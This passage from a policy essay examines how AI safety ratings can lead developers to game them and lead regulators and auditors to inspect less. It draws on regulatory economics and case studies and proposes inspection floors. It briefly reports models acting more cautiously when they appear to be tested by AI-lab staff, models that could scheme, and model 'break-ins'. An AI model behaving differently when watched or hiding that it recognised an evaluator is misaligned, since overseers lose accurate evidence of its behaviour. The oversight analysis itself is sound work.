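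The payroll evidence is more convincing, and it matters for AI because a developer near a capability threshold can either build a weaker model or report a weaker one. The developer gives up much less by misreporting. French researchers could check firms' claims against payroll records, but the AI Office has no such record of what a model can do and would have to run or commission its own tests.

### Support that makes a low rating worth keeping

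Reserving help for developers with low safety ratings can reward them for keeping their ratings low. The economist James Buchanan called this kind of problem the Samaritan's dilemma in a 1975 essay. A kind person would rather help someone in need than refuse, even if the need was avoidable, so people who expect help have less reason to avoid needing it. The helper might do better to announce that no help will come, but few people will believe this if they know the helper will give in.

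Organizations have a similar problem, known as the soft budget constraint. The economist János Kornai used the term for state-owned firms in socialist economies, which could overspend because the government would cover their losses. A firm with a hard budget constraint has to cover its own costs or close.

An AI regulator could easily end up in this position. Suppose an unsafe developer will cause 10 units of harm, and a team of experts that costs 2 would cut the harm by 6. Once the developer is unsafe, sending the team makes the public better off by 4. The regulator will probably do so even if it said beforehand that it wouldn't, and the developer can count on getting that help.

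In the earlier example, a low-rated developer saved 3 by becoming safe, because that cost 5 and staying unsafe cost 8. Support worth more than 3 to low-rated developers removes that reason to improve:

| Support | Cost of staying unsafe | Cost of becoming safe | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 | Become safe |
| A benefit worth 2 to any low-rated developer | 6 | 5 | Become safe |
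| A benefit worth 4 to any low-rated developer | 4 | 5 | Stay unsafe |
| Help that takes 2 off the cost of becoming safe | 8 | 3 | Become safe |

The help in the last row encourages a developer to improve, because the developer gets nothing from it otherwise. It can also persuade developers that inspections alone would not. If becoming safe cost a developer 9, it would stay unsafe and pay 8. Help that cut the cost of becoming safe by 2, to 7, would lead it to become safe instead. A general benefit worth 2 would only reduce the cost of staying unsafe.

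Developers might put off repairs in the hope of getting this help later. With these numbers, waiting would leave them worse off, because they lose 8 for an extra year of being unsafe and the help saves them only 2. Waiting could benefit them if inspections were rare.

The limit of 3 applies when a developer has to pay for safety every year. If it could pay 5 once and stay safe for five years, staying unsafe would be cheaper only if the support were worth more than 7 a year. If it had to pay again with each new model, the limit would be closer to 3.

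*Externalities and Bailouts* (Wildasin, 1997) describes a similar contrast in local government, using a model of services that benefit people beyond the town that pays for them. A central government can encourage a town to provide enough of the service by matching what the town spends, which is like taking 2 off the cost of becoming safe. But if the central government will step in when the town provides too little, residents may be better off neglecting the service and waiting for a bailout. In Wildasin's simulations, larger towns were better able to get a bailout this way. A regulator might likewise find it hardest to refuse help to a big AI developer, since its failure could affect many more people.

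Swedish local governments provide some evidence. Pettersson-Lidbom (2010), in *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint*, studied the years 1979 to 1992, when the central government made 1,408 discretionary payments to them. The central government could not credibly promise to give no more than it had planned. Pettersson-Lidbom estimated that a local government increased its debt by more than 20% on average when it went from a hard to a soft budget constraint.

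The estimate has to separate the effect of expecting a bailout from the effect of the money troubles that lead to one, which is difficult because governments in trouble tend both to borrow and to get help. Extra debt is also easier to measure than neglected safety work. Still, the governments in the study seem to have become less careful when they expected help, even though they had to answer to voters for their finances.

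No AI rule yet offers large benefits to developers because their safety ratings are low.

### Standards that rise to match performance

A factory manager in a planned economy who beat this year's target could expect a higher one next year, and so had reason not to beat it by much. The economist Martin Weitzman modeled this "ratchet effect" in his 1980 paper *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*. A regulator that raises its requirements for AI developers that do well could give them the same reason to hold back.

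In the model, the target changes each year according to the rule

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \delta + \lambda\,(y_t - q_t)$$

Here $q_t$ is this year's target and $y_t$ is this year's performance. The target rises by $\delta$ every year whatever happens. It also rises by a fraction $\lambda$ of the amount by which performance beat the target. Suppose a developer gains $b$ for every point above the target, for instance through lighter scrutiny, and loses $b$ for every point below it. If it discounts future gains at a rate $r$ per year, an extra point of performance this year is worth

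$$b \cdot \frac{r}{r + \lambda}$$

For example, let $b$ be 10, $r$ be 10% and $\lambda$ be one half. One extra point earns the developer 10 this year. But it also raises next year's target by half a point, so the developer loses 5 that year. The year after, the target is a quarter of a point higher and the developer loses 2.5, and so on. These losses eventually add up to 10, the entire gain. The extra point is worth something only because the developer cares more about this year than about later ones. After discounting, the losses come to 8.33, which leaves a net gain of 1.67.

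| Share of the extra performance added to next year's target ($\lambda$) | Value of an extra point |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.67 |
| 1 | 0.91 |

If an extra point takes 3 units of safety work, the developer will do the work when the standard doesn't depend on its past performance, but not when a ratchet adds half of the improvement to next year's target. The ratchet reduces the value of lasting improvements just as much. A single repair that adds a point every year is worth 110 without the ratchet and about 18 with it.

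The problem is worse when developers are patient. At a discount rate of 2% instead of 10%, an extra point is worth only 0.38. In the earlier model of rating tiers, a patient developer preferred real improvement to gaming because the improvement lasted. Here the higher target also lasts, so a patient developer does less.

Regulators have good reason to raise safety standards as AI becomes more capable, and the model is consistent with doing so. The automatic increase $\delta$ does not change the value of an extra point. Only the part of the increase that depends on the developer's own performance discourages the developer from earning one.

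The EU Code contains a mild version of the ratchet. Developers' safety frameworks must be at least "state of the art", which the Code defines as the forefront of research and practice, beyond what companies generally accept as best practice. If a developer invents a better safeguard and starts using it, the safeguard may become part of the standard it must meet in future. The leading developer is the most exposed to this because it moves the forefront, so it might decide not to use an expensive safeguard it has developed. But its rivals would have to match the safeguard too, and a leader that could provide it more cheaply than they could might welcome that.

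The Code also calls for companies to review each year whether they have followed their own frameworks. A company that promises more has more ways to fall short, so it has a reason to write a modest framework even if it plans to do better. SaferAI's scores create the opposite incentive because they reward firm commitments.

The size of the ratchet effect in AI is unknown. The Code does not specify how quickly a new safeguard becomes state of the art, and nobody has estimated $\lambda$ for an AI developer.

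### Reasons to score high anyway

Developers make money by selling capable models, so a low capability score can lose them customers. The EU exemption counts general capabilities as well as dangerous ones, which makes it harder to understate a model's abilities. A company that advertised a new model as better than last year's flagship would struggle to convince the AI Office that the new model scored no higher, because the office could check the advertisements.

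Even alarming results can be good publicity. The policy writer Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evidence of dangerous abilities also suggests that a model is powerful. In his view, tests showing that OpenAI's models could scheme and plan helped the company claim it was on the way to human-level AI. Developers choose which findings to feature when they release a model, and he thinks they have used somewhat frightening ones to their advantage. Leicht argues from incentives and offers no measurements. His argument also applies best when tests have few consequences, as he says was the case when he wrote. A developer might be less eager to publicize its model's hacking skills if a high score led to months of outside testing.

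Reputation gives developers a reason to avoid poor safety ratings and to publicize their improvements. Williams and colleagues suggest that a company known for safety may earn a "trust premium" with customers, business partners and potential employees. It may also have more influence over future rules. This incentive should be strongest when ratings are public.

At least one company has treated uncertainty about a threshold as a reason for more caution. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections even though it had not established that the model's capabilities required them. Williams and colleagues mention this to show how hard it is for a developer to assess even its own model, but a developer trying to stay under a threshold would also have done the opposite. However, Anthropic was following its own rule and could expect praise for its caution.

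A company would also find it hard to secretly understate a model's abilities. It would need the cooperation of the people who run the tests, and under the Code it should keep detailed records of those tests for at least ten years. An employee could report the deception, or the records could surface in a lawsuit. Holding back a safety improvement is easier to hide, since managers only have to give other work priority.

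These pressures are probably weakest where a score matters to the regulator but not to customers. Few people choose a chatbot for its knowledge of dangerous pathogens, so a developer could report a low score on a biological weapons test without losing many sales. If the model were clearly better overall, its general benchmark scores would still reduce the developer's chances of an exemption. The temptation would be greatest with a smaller model that is close to the flagship in general ability and uncertain on one dangerous skill, which is also the kind of model the exemption exists for.

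## Why auditors and regulators may look less closely

The regulator in the worked examples always follows its rule and inspects high-rated developers with a probability of 0.1 every year, whatever happens to its budget or staff. Real auditors and regulators have budgets, careers and clients to think about, and a high safety rating gives them reasons to look even less closely than the rule requires.

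### Four reasons to relax

The simplest reason is money. In the earlier example, a regulator with nine inspections a year spent eight on low-rated developers and one on high-rated ones. If its budget fell by a ninth, it would probably cancel the inspection of the high-rated group, because that one seems least likely to find a problem. The chance of inspection would then drop from 0.1 to zero for every developer in that group, including any that had gamed its rating to get there.

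A high safety rating helps inspectors defend a decision to skip a developer that later has an accident. Suppose an inspector has to skip one of two developers, each with a 10% chance of a serious accident. If the skipped developer has an accident, the inspector gets 10 units of blame if its rating was low but only 2 if it was high, because the inspector can point to the rating. The expected blame is 1 unit for skipping the low-rated developer and 0.2 for skipping the high-rated one, so an inspector who wants to avoid blame will skip the high-rated one even though the two are equally dangerous. An agency that awarded the rating itself has another reason not to re-examine it, because withdrawing it would mean admitting a mistake.

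Some overseers also depend on the developers they examine. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays can lose the contract by reporting bad news. An evaluator that takes no fee may still need the developer's permission to test unreleased models or talk to staff, and it could lose that access if its report is harsh.

Finally, overseers who stop visiting a developer lose skill and information. Inspectors who knew its systems move to other jobs, and tests designed for older models may miss problems in newer ones. The next visit then takes more work and is less likely to find anything, which makes it easier to justify skipping that visit too.

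### How skipped inspections protect a rating

Without inspections, a regulator gets little evidence that a rating is wrong. Suppose the ratings of twenty developers are worthless, with three unsafe developers among the ten rated high and three among the ten rated low. Each year the regulator inspects eight low-rated developers and one high-rated developer, and it always spots the unsafe ones. On average, it finds 2.4 unsafe developers with low ratings and 0.3 with high ratings. It therefore records eight times as many problems in the low-rated group, and the ratings appear to work.

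A careful regulator would compare the share of inspections that find a problem, which is 30% in both groups. But it visits the high-rated group only once a year, so there is a 17% chance that it will have found no problems there after five years. If it cancels the yearly visit, it will get no results from that group to compare.

Ratings also go out of date. If all ten high-rated developers start out safe, and each has a 10% chance per year of letting its practices slip, about four will be unsafe after five years. A regulator that never visited them would still have all ten on file as safe. English inspectors ran into this problem when they returned to schools they had long exempted.

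An accident, a complaint or a whistleblower can still expose a false rating. But an accident does so only after the damage is done, and employees may not know about problems that their employer has never looked for.

### Why paying auditors to catch violations can fail

If overseers relax because nothing rewards them for looking hard, paying them for what they find might help, but it can also backfire. *Both eyes open* (Bova et al., 2024) explains why using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy the strategies of more successful peers.

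In their model, AI companies race to bring new products to market, and skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. The government requires every company to have an auditor. The game then has three steps:

1. The auditor chooses its quality. High-quality auditing costs 1 more than low-quality auditing. In the main simulations, a high-quality auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time and a low-quality one never does.
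2. The companies see which kind of auditor they have. The government can't tell.
3. Each company decides how to behave. It can always be safe, never be safe, or be safe only under a high-quality auditor.

Paying every auditor the same amount doesn't help, because a low-quality auditor still saves 1. Bova et al. therefore compare two other schemes. Under "adversarial incentives", the government pays a bounty for each unsafe company an auditor catches. Under "vigilant incentives", it pays every auditor but takes the money back from any that missed an unsafe company. With a payment of 1.2, auditors earn:

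| How companies behave | Bounty, high-quality auditor | Bounty, low-quality auditor | Vigilant payment, high-quality auditor | Vigilant payment, low-quality auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never safe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a high-quality auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bounty makes low-quality auditing the better choice in every row. A larger bounty would improve auditing only temporarily. If it were 5, a high-quality auditor would earn an average of 2 when companies are never safe, since it would collect the bounty 60% of the time and pay 1 for its better tools. Auditors would then invest in quality, and companies would respond by acting safely. With nothing to catch, high-quality auditors would lose 1. Once they cut back, companies could return to unsafe behavior with less risk of being caught. Bova et al. found that no amount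 of spending on bounties made a meaningful difference to how companies behaved.

The vigilant payment does better in the last row. A high-quality auditor keeps its payment because the companies it audits are safe. A low-quality auditor loses it, because its companies are unsafe and it missed them. High-quality auditing pays when the payment $g$ satisfies

$$g > \frac{c}{1 - p_l^2}$$

where $c$ is the extra cost of high-quality auditing and $p_l$ is the chance that a low-quality auditor catches an unsafe company. With $c$ at 1 and $p_l$ at 0, any payment above 1 is enough. If low-quality auditors caught 30% of unsafe companies, it would have to exceed 1.10.

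Under the vigilant scheme, if companies are safe whoever audits them (the first row), a low-quality auditor earns 1.2 and a high-quality one only 0.2. Auditors can then become complacent, which lets unsafe behavior return. In the simulations, many auditors, but not all, chose high quality where it mattered most.

The scheme also needs a government that finds out what auditors missed, and the table assumes that it always does. If it discovers only a fraction $q$ of the misses, a low-quality auditor expects to keep $g(1-q)$, and high-quality auditing pays only if $g$ is greater than $1/q$. The payment then has to be more than twice the extra cost of good auditing if the government discovers half of the misses, and more than ten times that cost if it discovers one in ten. A regulator that stops inspecting high-rated developers because an auditor has approved them would make this scheme much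 more expensive, or useless.

Bova et al. call government monitoring essential. They compared auditors with a government that inspects companies directly and is equally good at detection. The government deterred more unsafe behavior, but it also slowed companies down when the risks were low and society would have preferred speed.

Much of this depends on the assumption that companies can judge their auditors and the government can't. This is plausible because a company watches its auditors at work, while a regulator may see only their report. If companies couldn't tell good auditors from bad ones, they couldn't relax only when they had a bad one, and a bounty would probably work better. Bova et al. point out that a bounty would still give auditors a reason to exaggerate what they find, and warn that a reputation system could work like a bounty if it gave its best scores to auditors that reported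 the most violations.

Regulators face the same problem if legislators judge them by the number of violations they find. When inspections keep a developer careful, regulators have no violations to report, so effective inspections can look like a waste of money.

### An experiment with pollution auditors in India

In the Indian state of Gujarat, certain highly polluting plants must have a private auditor measure their pollution three times a year and report to the state regulator. The plants choose and pay their auditors. The formal safeguards were strong. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit a plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for false reports.

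Plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees to carry out. Many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too unreliable to use in enforcement, so its own review of them was mostly a formality.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. Roughly half kept the old system. For the others, chosen at random, the researchers made four changes:

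1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. They paid the auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
3. They sent independent engineers to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
4. In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500.

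To measure cheating under the old system, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at some plants that had kept it. They found that 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than very low ones.

The new system cut false readings of this kind by 80%. In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their auditors reported more truthfully at the plants that had not hired them, so the participation of better auditors does not fully explain the drop.

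About six months after the last audits, average pollution at plants in the new system was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which risked the regulator's harshest penalties if auditors reported honestly.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. They argue that the changes support each other. If auditors were randomly assigned but no one repeated their readings, for example, a plant could bribe whichever auditor it got. The researchers also have some evidence that tying auditors' pay to accuracy helped in the second year, though that evidence doesn't come from the experiment's randomization.

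The new system resembles the vigilant payment in Bova et al.'s model. Under both, an auditor earns money for a clean report as long as it is true, so good behavior by the plants doesn't put honest auditors out of business. Both also need someone to check the auditor's work, which is easier for pollution than for AI because engineers can measure the same chimney with the same instruments, while teams testing an AI model may disagree about what to measure.

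### Workplaces exempt from routine inspections

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US agency for workplace safety, has exempted the best-performing workplaces from routine inspections since 1982 through its Voluntary Protection Programs. To join, a workplace needs a good safety management system and an injury rate below its industry's average in at least one of the past three years. A team of about three to five people visits the workplace for around four days before OSHA accepts it. OSHA then reviews workplaces in the top tier, called Star, every three to five years. It still inspects members after a death, a serious injury or a complaint.

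According to the Government Accountability Office's *OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs* (2009), OSHA's headquarters gave each region a target for new members, and the programs grew from 1,039 workplaces in 2003 to 2,174 in 2008. The targets gave regional staff a clear reason to approve members but no similar reason to remove them.

GAO reviewed 30 members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs where workers had died between January 2003 and August 2008. OSHA let 17 of them stay in the programs until their next scheduled review and put five on one-year conditional status. Another five withdrew voluntarily, and inspectors were still investigating the other three. One of the 17 had three deaths. Another, which OSHA kept in the top tier, had seven serious violations connected with a death.

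GAO criticized how OSHA responded to these deaths. OSHA's regional offices had no record in the programs' files of whether anyone had reconsidered a workplace's membership after a death.

In 2007, 12% of members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Program had an average injury rate above their industry's. The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *Voluntary Protection Program* (2013) found that 157 of 1,834 members had high injury rates and that OSHA had cited another 79 for serious, willful or repeated violations. OSHA let most of them stay. Its rules allowed a workplace with a high injury rate to remain a member for up to six years, because it took three or four years to establish the rate and the workplace then had two more to reduce it.

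OSHA replied that injury rates are only one of many things it considers, and that a workplace with an above-average rate isn't necessarily failing to protect its workers. Rates can indeed mislead. At a site with 50 employees, a single injury in a year makes the rate 2 per 100, which can push the site above the average. That is a good reason to use a three-year average. The inspector general accepted the averaging, but said OSHA had not justified waiting so long to act.

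Most members reported injury rates below their industry's average, but OSHA did little to verify those reports. In almost 80% of the cases GAO reviewed, regional staff hadn't obtained the approval they needed to check a workplace's injury figures against medical records. At 35% of the workplaces GAO could check, the reported injury rate didn't match the one OSHA noted on its visit. Some employees told GAO that managers used the programs' injury limits to pressure workers not to report injuries.

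Tight budgets also made the reviews weaker. To save resources, OSHA let two regions check only one or two of the four required parts of a workplace's safety system. It ended the experiment after learning that the parts were too closely connected to judge separately. By 2012, it had also failed to review 11% of members on time. GAO warned that as the programs grew, managing them left fewer resources for other workplaces, though the exemption was supposed to free up inspectors.

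Both reviews show that OSHA was slow to act on bad news about workplaces it had publicly called models of safety, even when a worker had died. They don't show that the exemption made workplaces more dangerous, because nobody had compared members with similar workplaces that OSHA inspected normally.

### The EPA's program for environmental leaders

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ran a similar program, Performance Track, from 2000 to 2009. Members needed a system for managing their environmental impact, a good compliance record, contact with the local community, and a few voluntary goals that went beyond the law. In return, the EPA praised them publicly, relaxed some paperwork and made them a low priority for routine inspections.

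According to EPA's *Low Priority for Routine Inspections*, members' own management systems and audits should help prevent violations, and fewer visits would save members time. The agency could still inspect a member if it had information that serious problems might exist. But it defined routine inspections as those it makes without such information, so cutting them back made it more dependent on tips and on what members told it.

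*Performance Track Could Improve Program Design and Management to Ensure Value* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2007) examined a random sample of 40 members of the EPA's Performance Track program. Five of them, including two chemical plants, had not been inspected for at least five years. The inspector general's office had to leave these five out when it compared members' compliance with that of their industries, because they had no inspection results to compare. Under the EPA's admission rules, the same lack of inspections would have looked like a clean record.

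Of the other 35 members, 22 had no compliance problems and 13 did worse than their industry on at least one measure. Of the 27 members that reported toxic releases, 22 were below their industry's average. The program attracted many good performers, but the EPA called its members top performers without having checked whether they were better than their peers.

The EPA was also reluctant to remove members. About a quarter of them had received a notice of violation in the previous five years, yet by August 2006 the EPA had not asked any to leave because of violations. When its databases showed a violation, staff investigated whether the entry was a mistake instead of asking the member to prove that it was. The data did contain errors, so some checking was necessary. But staff had more reason to do the members' work for them because each violation also embarrassed the program.

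EPA staff visited about 10% of member facilities each year, and at first they often found that the required management systems were inadequate. The agency responded by requiring an independent assessment before a facility could join, and 25 facilities whose applications had looked acceptable left the program.

The EPA accepted all of the watchdog's recommendations but disputed parts of its report. Only two of the 30 members that had completed a three-year cycle met all their voluntary goals, but the agency said it had encouraged ambitious goals that it didn't expect members to meet in full. Members met more than half of the individual goals, which the agency considered a success.

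Coglianese and Nash (2014), in *Performance Track's Postmortem*, were more critical. They found that members stood out most for their habit of reaching out to government and community groups. Members tended to release fewer toxic chemicals than the applicants the EPA rejected. But when Coglianese and Nash adjusted for the chemicals' toxicity and the risk to people nearby, members posed disproportionately high risks to their communities compared with nonmembers. AI safety ratings that reward companies for answering questionnaires could similarly favor companies that are good at public relations.

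The program is a poor test of what happens when inspections fall, because state inspections of members mostly continued while federal ones declined. States carry out most environmental inspections, and the EPA counted only 11 of 57 states and territories that gave members low priority for inspection, though it later said the count was incomplete.

The EPA program also took a lot of staff to run. In 2006, it had about 28 full-time employees for just over 400 members. Some EPA officials doubted that providing special benefits to so few facilities was a good use of their time, and Coglianese and Nash think concerns about resources probably contributed to the agency's decision to end the program.

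### Who pays AI evaluators and what they get to see

AI companies choose most of their outside evaluators. The White House accord calls for outside auditors or evaluators but doesn't specify who is qualified, what makes them independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, a company could hire the firm that designed its safety controls, or give an evaluator such a narrow task that it misses the main risks. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the gaps she identifies in the accord are a fair concern.

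She proposes minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships, clear methods and independent reviews of auditors' work. Gujarat's auditors already needed qualifications and regular recertification, but 29% of the readings checked under that system were false. Of these proposals, independent reviews are closest to what worked in Gujarat, especially if reviewers repeat some of the tests instead of only checking paperwork.

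Payment would matter more if an audit determined how often a regulator inspects a developer. In the earlier example, moving from a low to a high rating saved an unsafe developer 7 in expected losses from inspections. The developer would therefore pay an auditor up to 7 more for a high rating than for an honest low one. If the regulator then inspected the developer less often, it would be less likely to discover that the rating was too high. Customers who care about safety could weaken this incentive. Bova et al. note that companies may be willing to pay more for a prestigious auditor, because a credible report helps them win users' trust.

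Evaluators that aren't paid by a developer still need its cooperation. METR has publicly criticized one of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic also asked METR to investigate the break-ins by Anthropic's models, so an evaluator that criticizes a developer publicly doesn't always lose access. But a company can choose which evaluators to invite, and outsiders may never learn about those it turned away.

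On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies as part of a plan to slow the development of more capable models. The evaluators would check that the slowdown was real. At Anthropic, they would have about the same access as the company's own risk teams and could publish their findings.

Some experts worry that evaluators would become too friendly with the people they are supposed to judge. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law at Newcastle University, calls the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, expects evaluators to find it hard to criticize people they drink with on Fridays.

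However, Chiodo also says that auditors need access to people above all, because a million documents can be as useless to them as none. Evaluators who work inside a company would find it much easier to talk to its staff, and they would keep up with its systems, which occasional visitors can't do. They would lose less skill and information than evaluators who stay away, but they would be more dependent on the company.

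The critics also object to Anthropic's control over what evaluators publish. Under Amodei's proposal, the company could remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information. He says it could not remove a finding just because it was unfavorable. Chiodo thinks reserving any right to redact defeats the purpose, and Edwards expects commercial and political interests to influence what the company removes.

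Some redaction is hard to avoid, since a full report might explain how to break into a company's systems. "Proprietary" is the most worrying category, because it could cover almost anything about how a model works. Readers of the published version can't tell whether Anthropic has kept to the rule about unfavorable findings, so someone outside the company would have to check the full report.

Even evaluators with good access may not see how a model normally behaves. Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks while changing who they appeared to be working for. The models tended to answer more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI lab. The differences were small on average, but an evaluator working inside an AI company might see slightly better behavior than the public does. Older models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they had recognized the user. Jacob Steinhardt,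 who leads Transluce, says newer models no longer do, which makes the effect harder to notice.

There may also be too few qualified auditors. Chiodo argues that an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team, because it can't properly examine work that none of its members understand. By that standard, auditing even one leading developer would take a large team. A regulator with a small budget would be strongly tempted to rely on the developer's own staff for the parts its auditors can't assess, or to accept a good rating and send the team elsewhere.

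## Designs that keep the incentive pointed at safety

A regulator can use safety ratings to plan its inspections without letting developers escape scrutiny by gaming the ratings. It can keep inspecting developers with high ratings, make the ratings harder to game, or reward developers with something other than fewer inspections. Each approach requires money or skilled staff, and each can fail.

### The inspection floor

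An inspection floor is a minimum level of scrutiny that no rating can remove. In the running example, becoming safe costs a developer 5. Gaming the rating costs 1, plus a loss of 10 if an inspector comes. If the regulator inspects high-rated developers with probability $p$, becoming safe is cheaper than gaming when

$$1 + 10p > 5$$

so $p$ must be above 0.4. The regulator in the example was using 0.1. The floor it needs depends on how hard the rating is to game:

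| Cost of gaming the rating | Inspection probability that high-rated developers must exceed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.1 |

If developers can game their safety ratings without effort or risk, the regulator has to inspect high-rated developers as often as low-rated ones, so the ratings don't reduce the number of inspections. Making the ratings harder to game lets the regulator lower the minimum inspection rate.

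Suppose the regulator inspects each high-rated developer with probability 0.41 a year and each low-rated one with probability 0.51, just enough to make safety the cheapest choice for both. With ten developers in each group, the regulator needs 9.2 inspections a year, slightly more than the nine it has. Once all twenty have high ratings, it needs 8.2. Without a floor on the inspection rate, it would need only two, so the floor adds about six inspections a year in the long run.

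Alternatively, the regulator can keep $p$ at 0.1 and raise the penalty for a falsely high rating. An unsafe developer caught gaming its rating must then lose more than 40, instead of 10. The regulator can also raise both, for example by inspecting with probability 0.2 and setting the loss above 20.

Large penalties let a regulator use fewer inspectors, but courts may not uphold them and a small developer may not be able to pay. They could also punish honest mistakes, since a developer can have an undeserved rating without knowing it. A regulator could reserve the full penalty for developers that misled the rater, though it would then have to prove that they did.

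### Inspections that find nothing

The calculation assumes that inspectors spot every unsafe developer they visit. If they spot only 60%, the floor rises from 0.4 to 0.67. If they spot 40% or fewer, even a visit every year is not enough.

This worry is realistic because thorough inspections cost more. In *Discretionary Enforcement and Strategic Compliance* (Baris, Gupta and Araral, 2025), 164 people in India, Singapore and Kazakhstan played an inspection game. Those in the regulator's role chose the cheap inspection, which was less likely to detect violations, in more than 60% of rounds. Thorough inspections made firms more compliant for about three rounds, while cheap ones had no immediate effect.

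Individual fines had no significant immediate effect either, so a rare penalty of 40 may deter less than calculated. Baris and colleagues conclude that a regulator with limited capacity gains most by improving the quality of its inspections. However, the firms in the game complied much more than the theory predicts, so a lower floor might be enough in practice, though players in a laboratory have far less at stake than an AI company.

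### Random visits and targeted ones

A regulator could choose which high-rated developers to visit by lottery or by its own judgment. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) bears on this choice. It reports a second experiment in Gujarat by the economists who ran the auditor experiment there. They worked with the pollution regulator to double the inspection rate at some plants, and assigned the extra visits at random. According to the research center J-PAL, the program guaranteed each of these plants one visit in the first quarter of the year and gave it a 66% chance of another in each later quarter.

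The extra visits increased compliance only slightly and turned up fewer extreme violators than the visits the regulator chose itself. When the regulator decided where to go, it inspected half of the plants less than once a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest could get ten visits. Duflo and colleagues estimated from a model of the regulator's choices that the visits it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones.

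A floor on random inspections leaves fewer targeted ones, which can prevent more harm. If a targeted inspection prevents 3 units of harm and a random one prevents 1, a regulator that switches three of its nine inspections from targeted to random prevents 21 units instead of 27, a drop of 22%. To make up the difference, the floor must prevent another 6 units by deterring developers from gaming their ratings.

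The experiment measured the effect of adding random visits, so it didn't test that kind of deterrence. An AI regulator would be deciding whether to remove visits for developers that had earned a rating. The Gujarat regulator also chose plants using its own signals of pollution, whereas a developer can work to change a public rating.

Even so, the result is a reason not to choose every visit by lottery. A regulator could choose the minimum number of visits by lottery and the rest by its own judgment, guided by evidence other than the rating, such as incidents and staff complaints. Duflo and colleagues found that the Gujarat regulator had poor information about pollution, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. An AI regulator would probably start with even less information.

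Random visits also show how accurate the ratings are. In the earlier example of worthless ratings, a regulator that visits one high-rated developer a year has a 17% chance of finding no problems in that group over five years. With four visits a year, the chance is below 0.1%.

### Does a floor waste scarce experts on safe developers?

The people who can do this work are scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that organizations specializing in outside safety evaluation of frontier AI have only a few hundred full-time staff. METR has about 21 to 50, and the UK AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. In the running example, raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.41 moves about three inspections a year to ten developers that look safe.

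A visit that finds nothing may still have done some good, because the developer may have stayed safe in case an inspector came. American bank examinations seem to have prevented bad loans even at banks with good ratings. Inspectors also make few visits when there are few developers. If five companies have high ratings, a floor of 0.4 means two visits a year. Inspectors can save more time by repeating only a sample of the tests behind a rating, as engineers did with 20% of the auditors' readings in Gujarat.

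The objection is stronger when many developers are unsafe. With nine inspections a year, the regulator in the example can maintain rates of 0.41 and 0.51 only if at least twelve of the twenty developers already have high ratings. With fewer, the floor diverts inspections from low-rated developers, which then find it cheaper to stay unsafe. With ten inspections, the regulator needs only two high-rated developers at the start. A small temporary increase in staff would therefore help a lot, and a regulator that can't get one may have to phase in the floor. The regulator should also postpone a routine visit if it has good evidence that another developer is dangerous now.

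### Triggers that are hard to manipulate

A regulator can avoid gaming by choosing which developers to inspect without using safety ratings. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), described in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026), would require a developer to have an IVO if it had trained a model using more than $10^{26}$ operations and, over three years, taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

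The bill blocks some ways around these limits. It counts affiliates' revenue and spending, so a company can't escape the limits by splitting itself up. It also counts spending regardless of how the company's accountants classify it, and includes the computing power used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

A company can still avoid the duty by being small on one measure. A developer that spent $30 billion but earned only $4 billion would not need an IVO. Measures of size also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues point out that the computing power used to run a model has become more important, but the bill's definition covers only training and modification. The bill lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so equally dangerous models could fall outside the rules if developers learn to build them with less computing power.

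Specialized models, which can be dangerous in one field but unimpressive overall, are another gap. Brundage and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable regulators could correct mistakes by quickly exempting developers that pose little risk. But these exemptions would bring back a judgment about safety that developers can try to influence.

The French firms that reported 49 employees show that even a simple number needs checking. Auditors already examine a company's revenue for other purposes. Computing power is harder to verify, although records from data centers could help. Size works best for setting the minimum level of scrutiny, because a large developer can't lower that minimum by improving its paperwork. The regulator can then use evidence of danger to decide on additional visits.

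### Gradual steps instead of a cutoff

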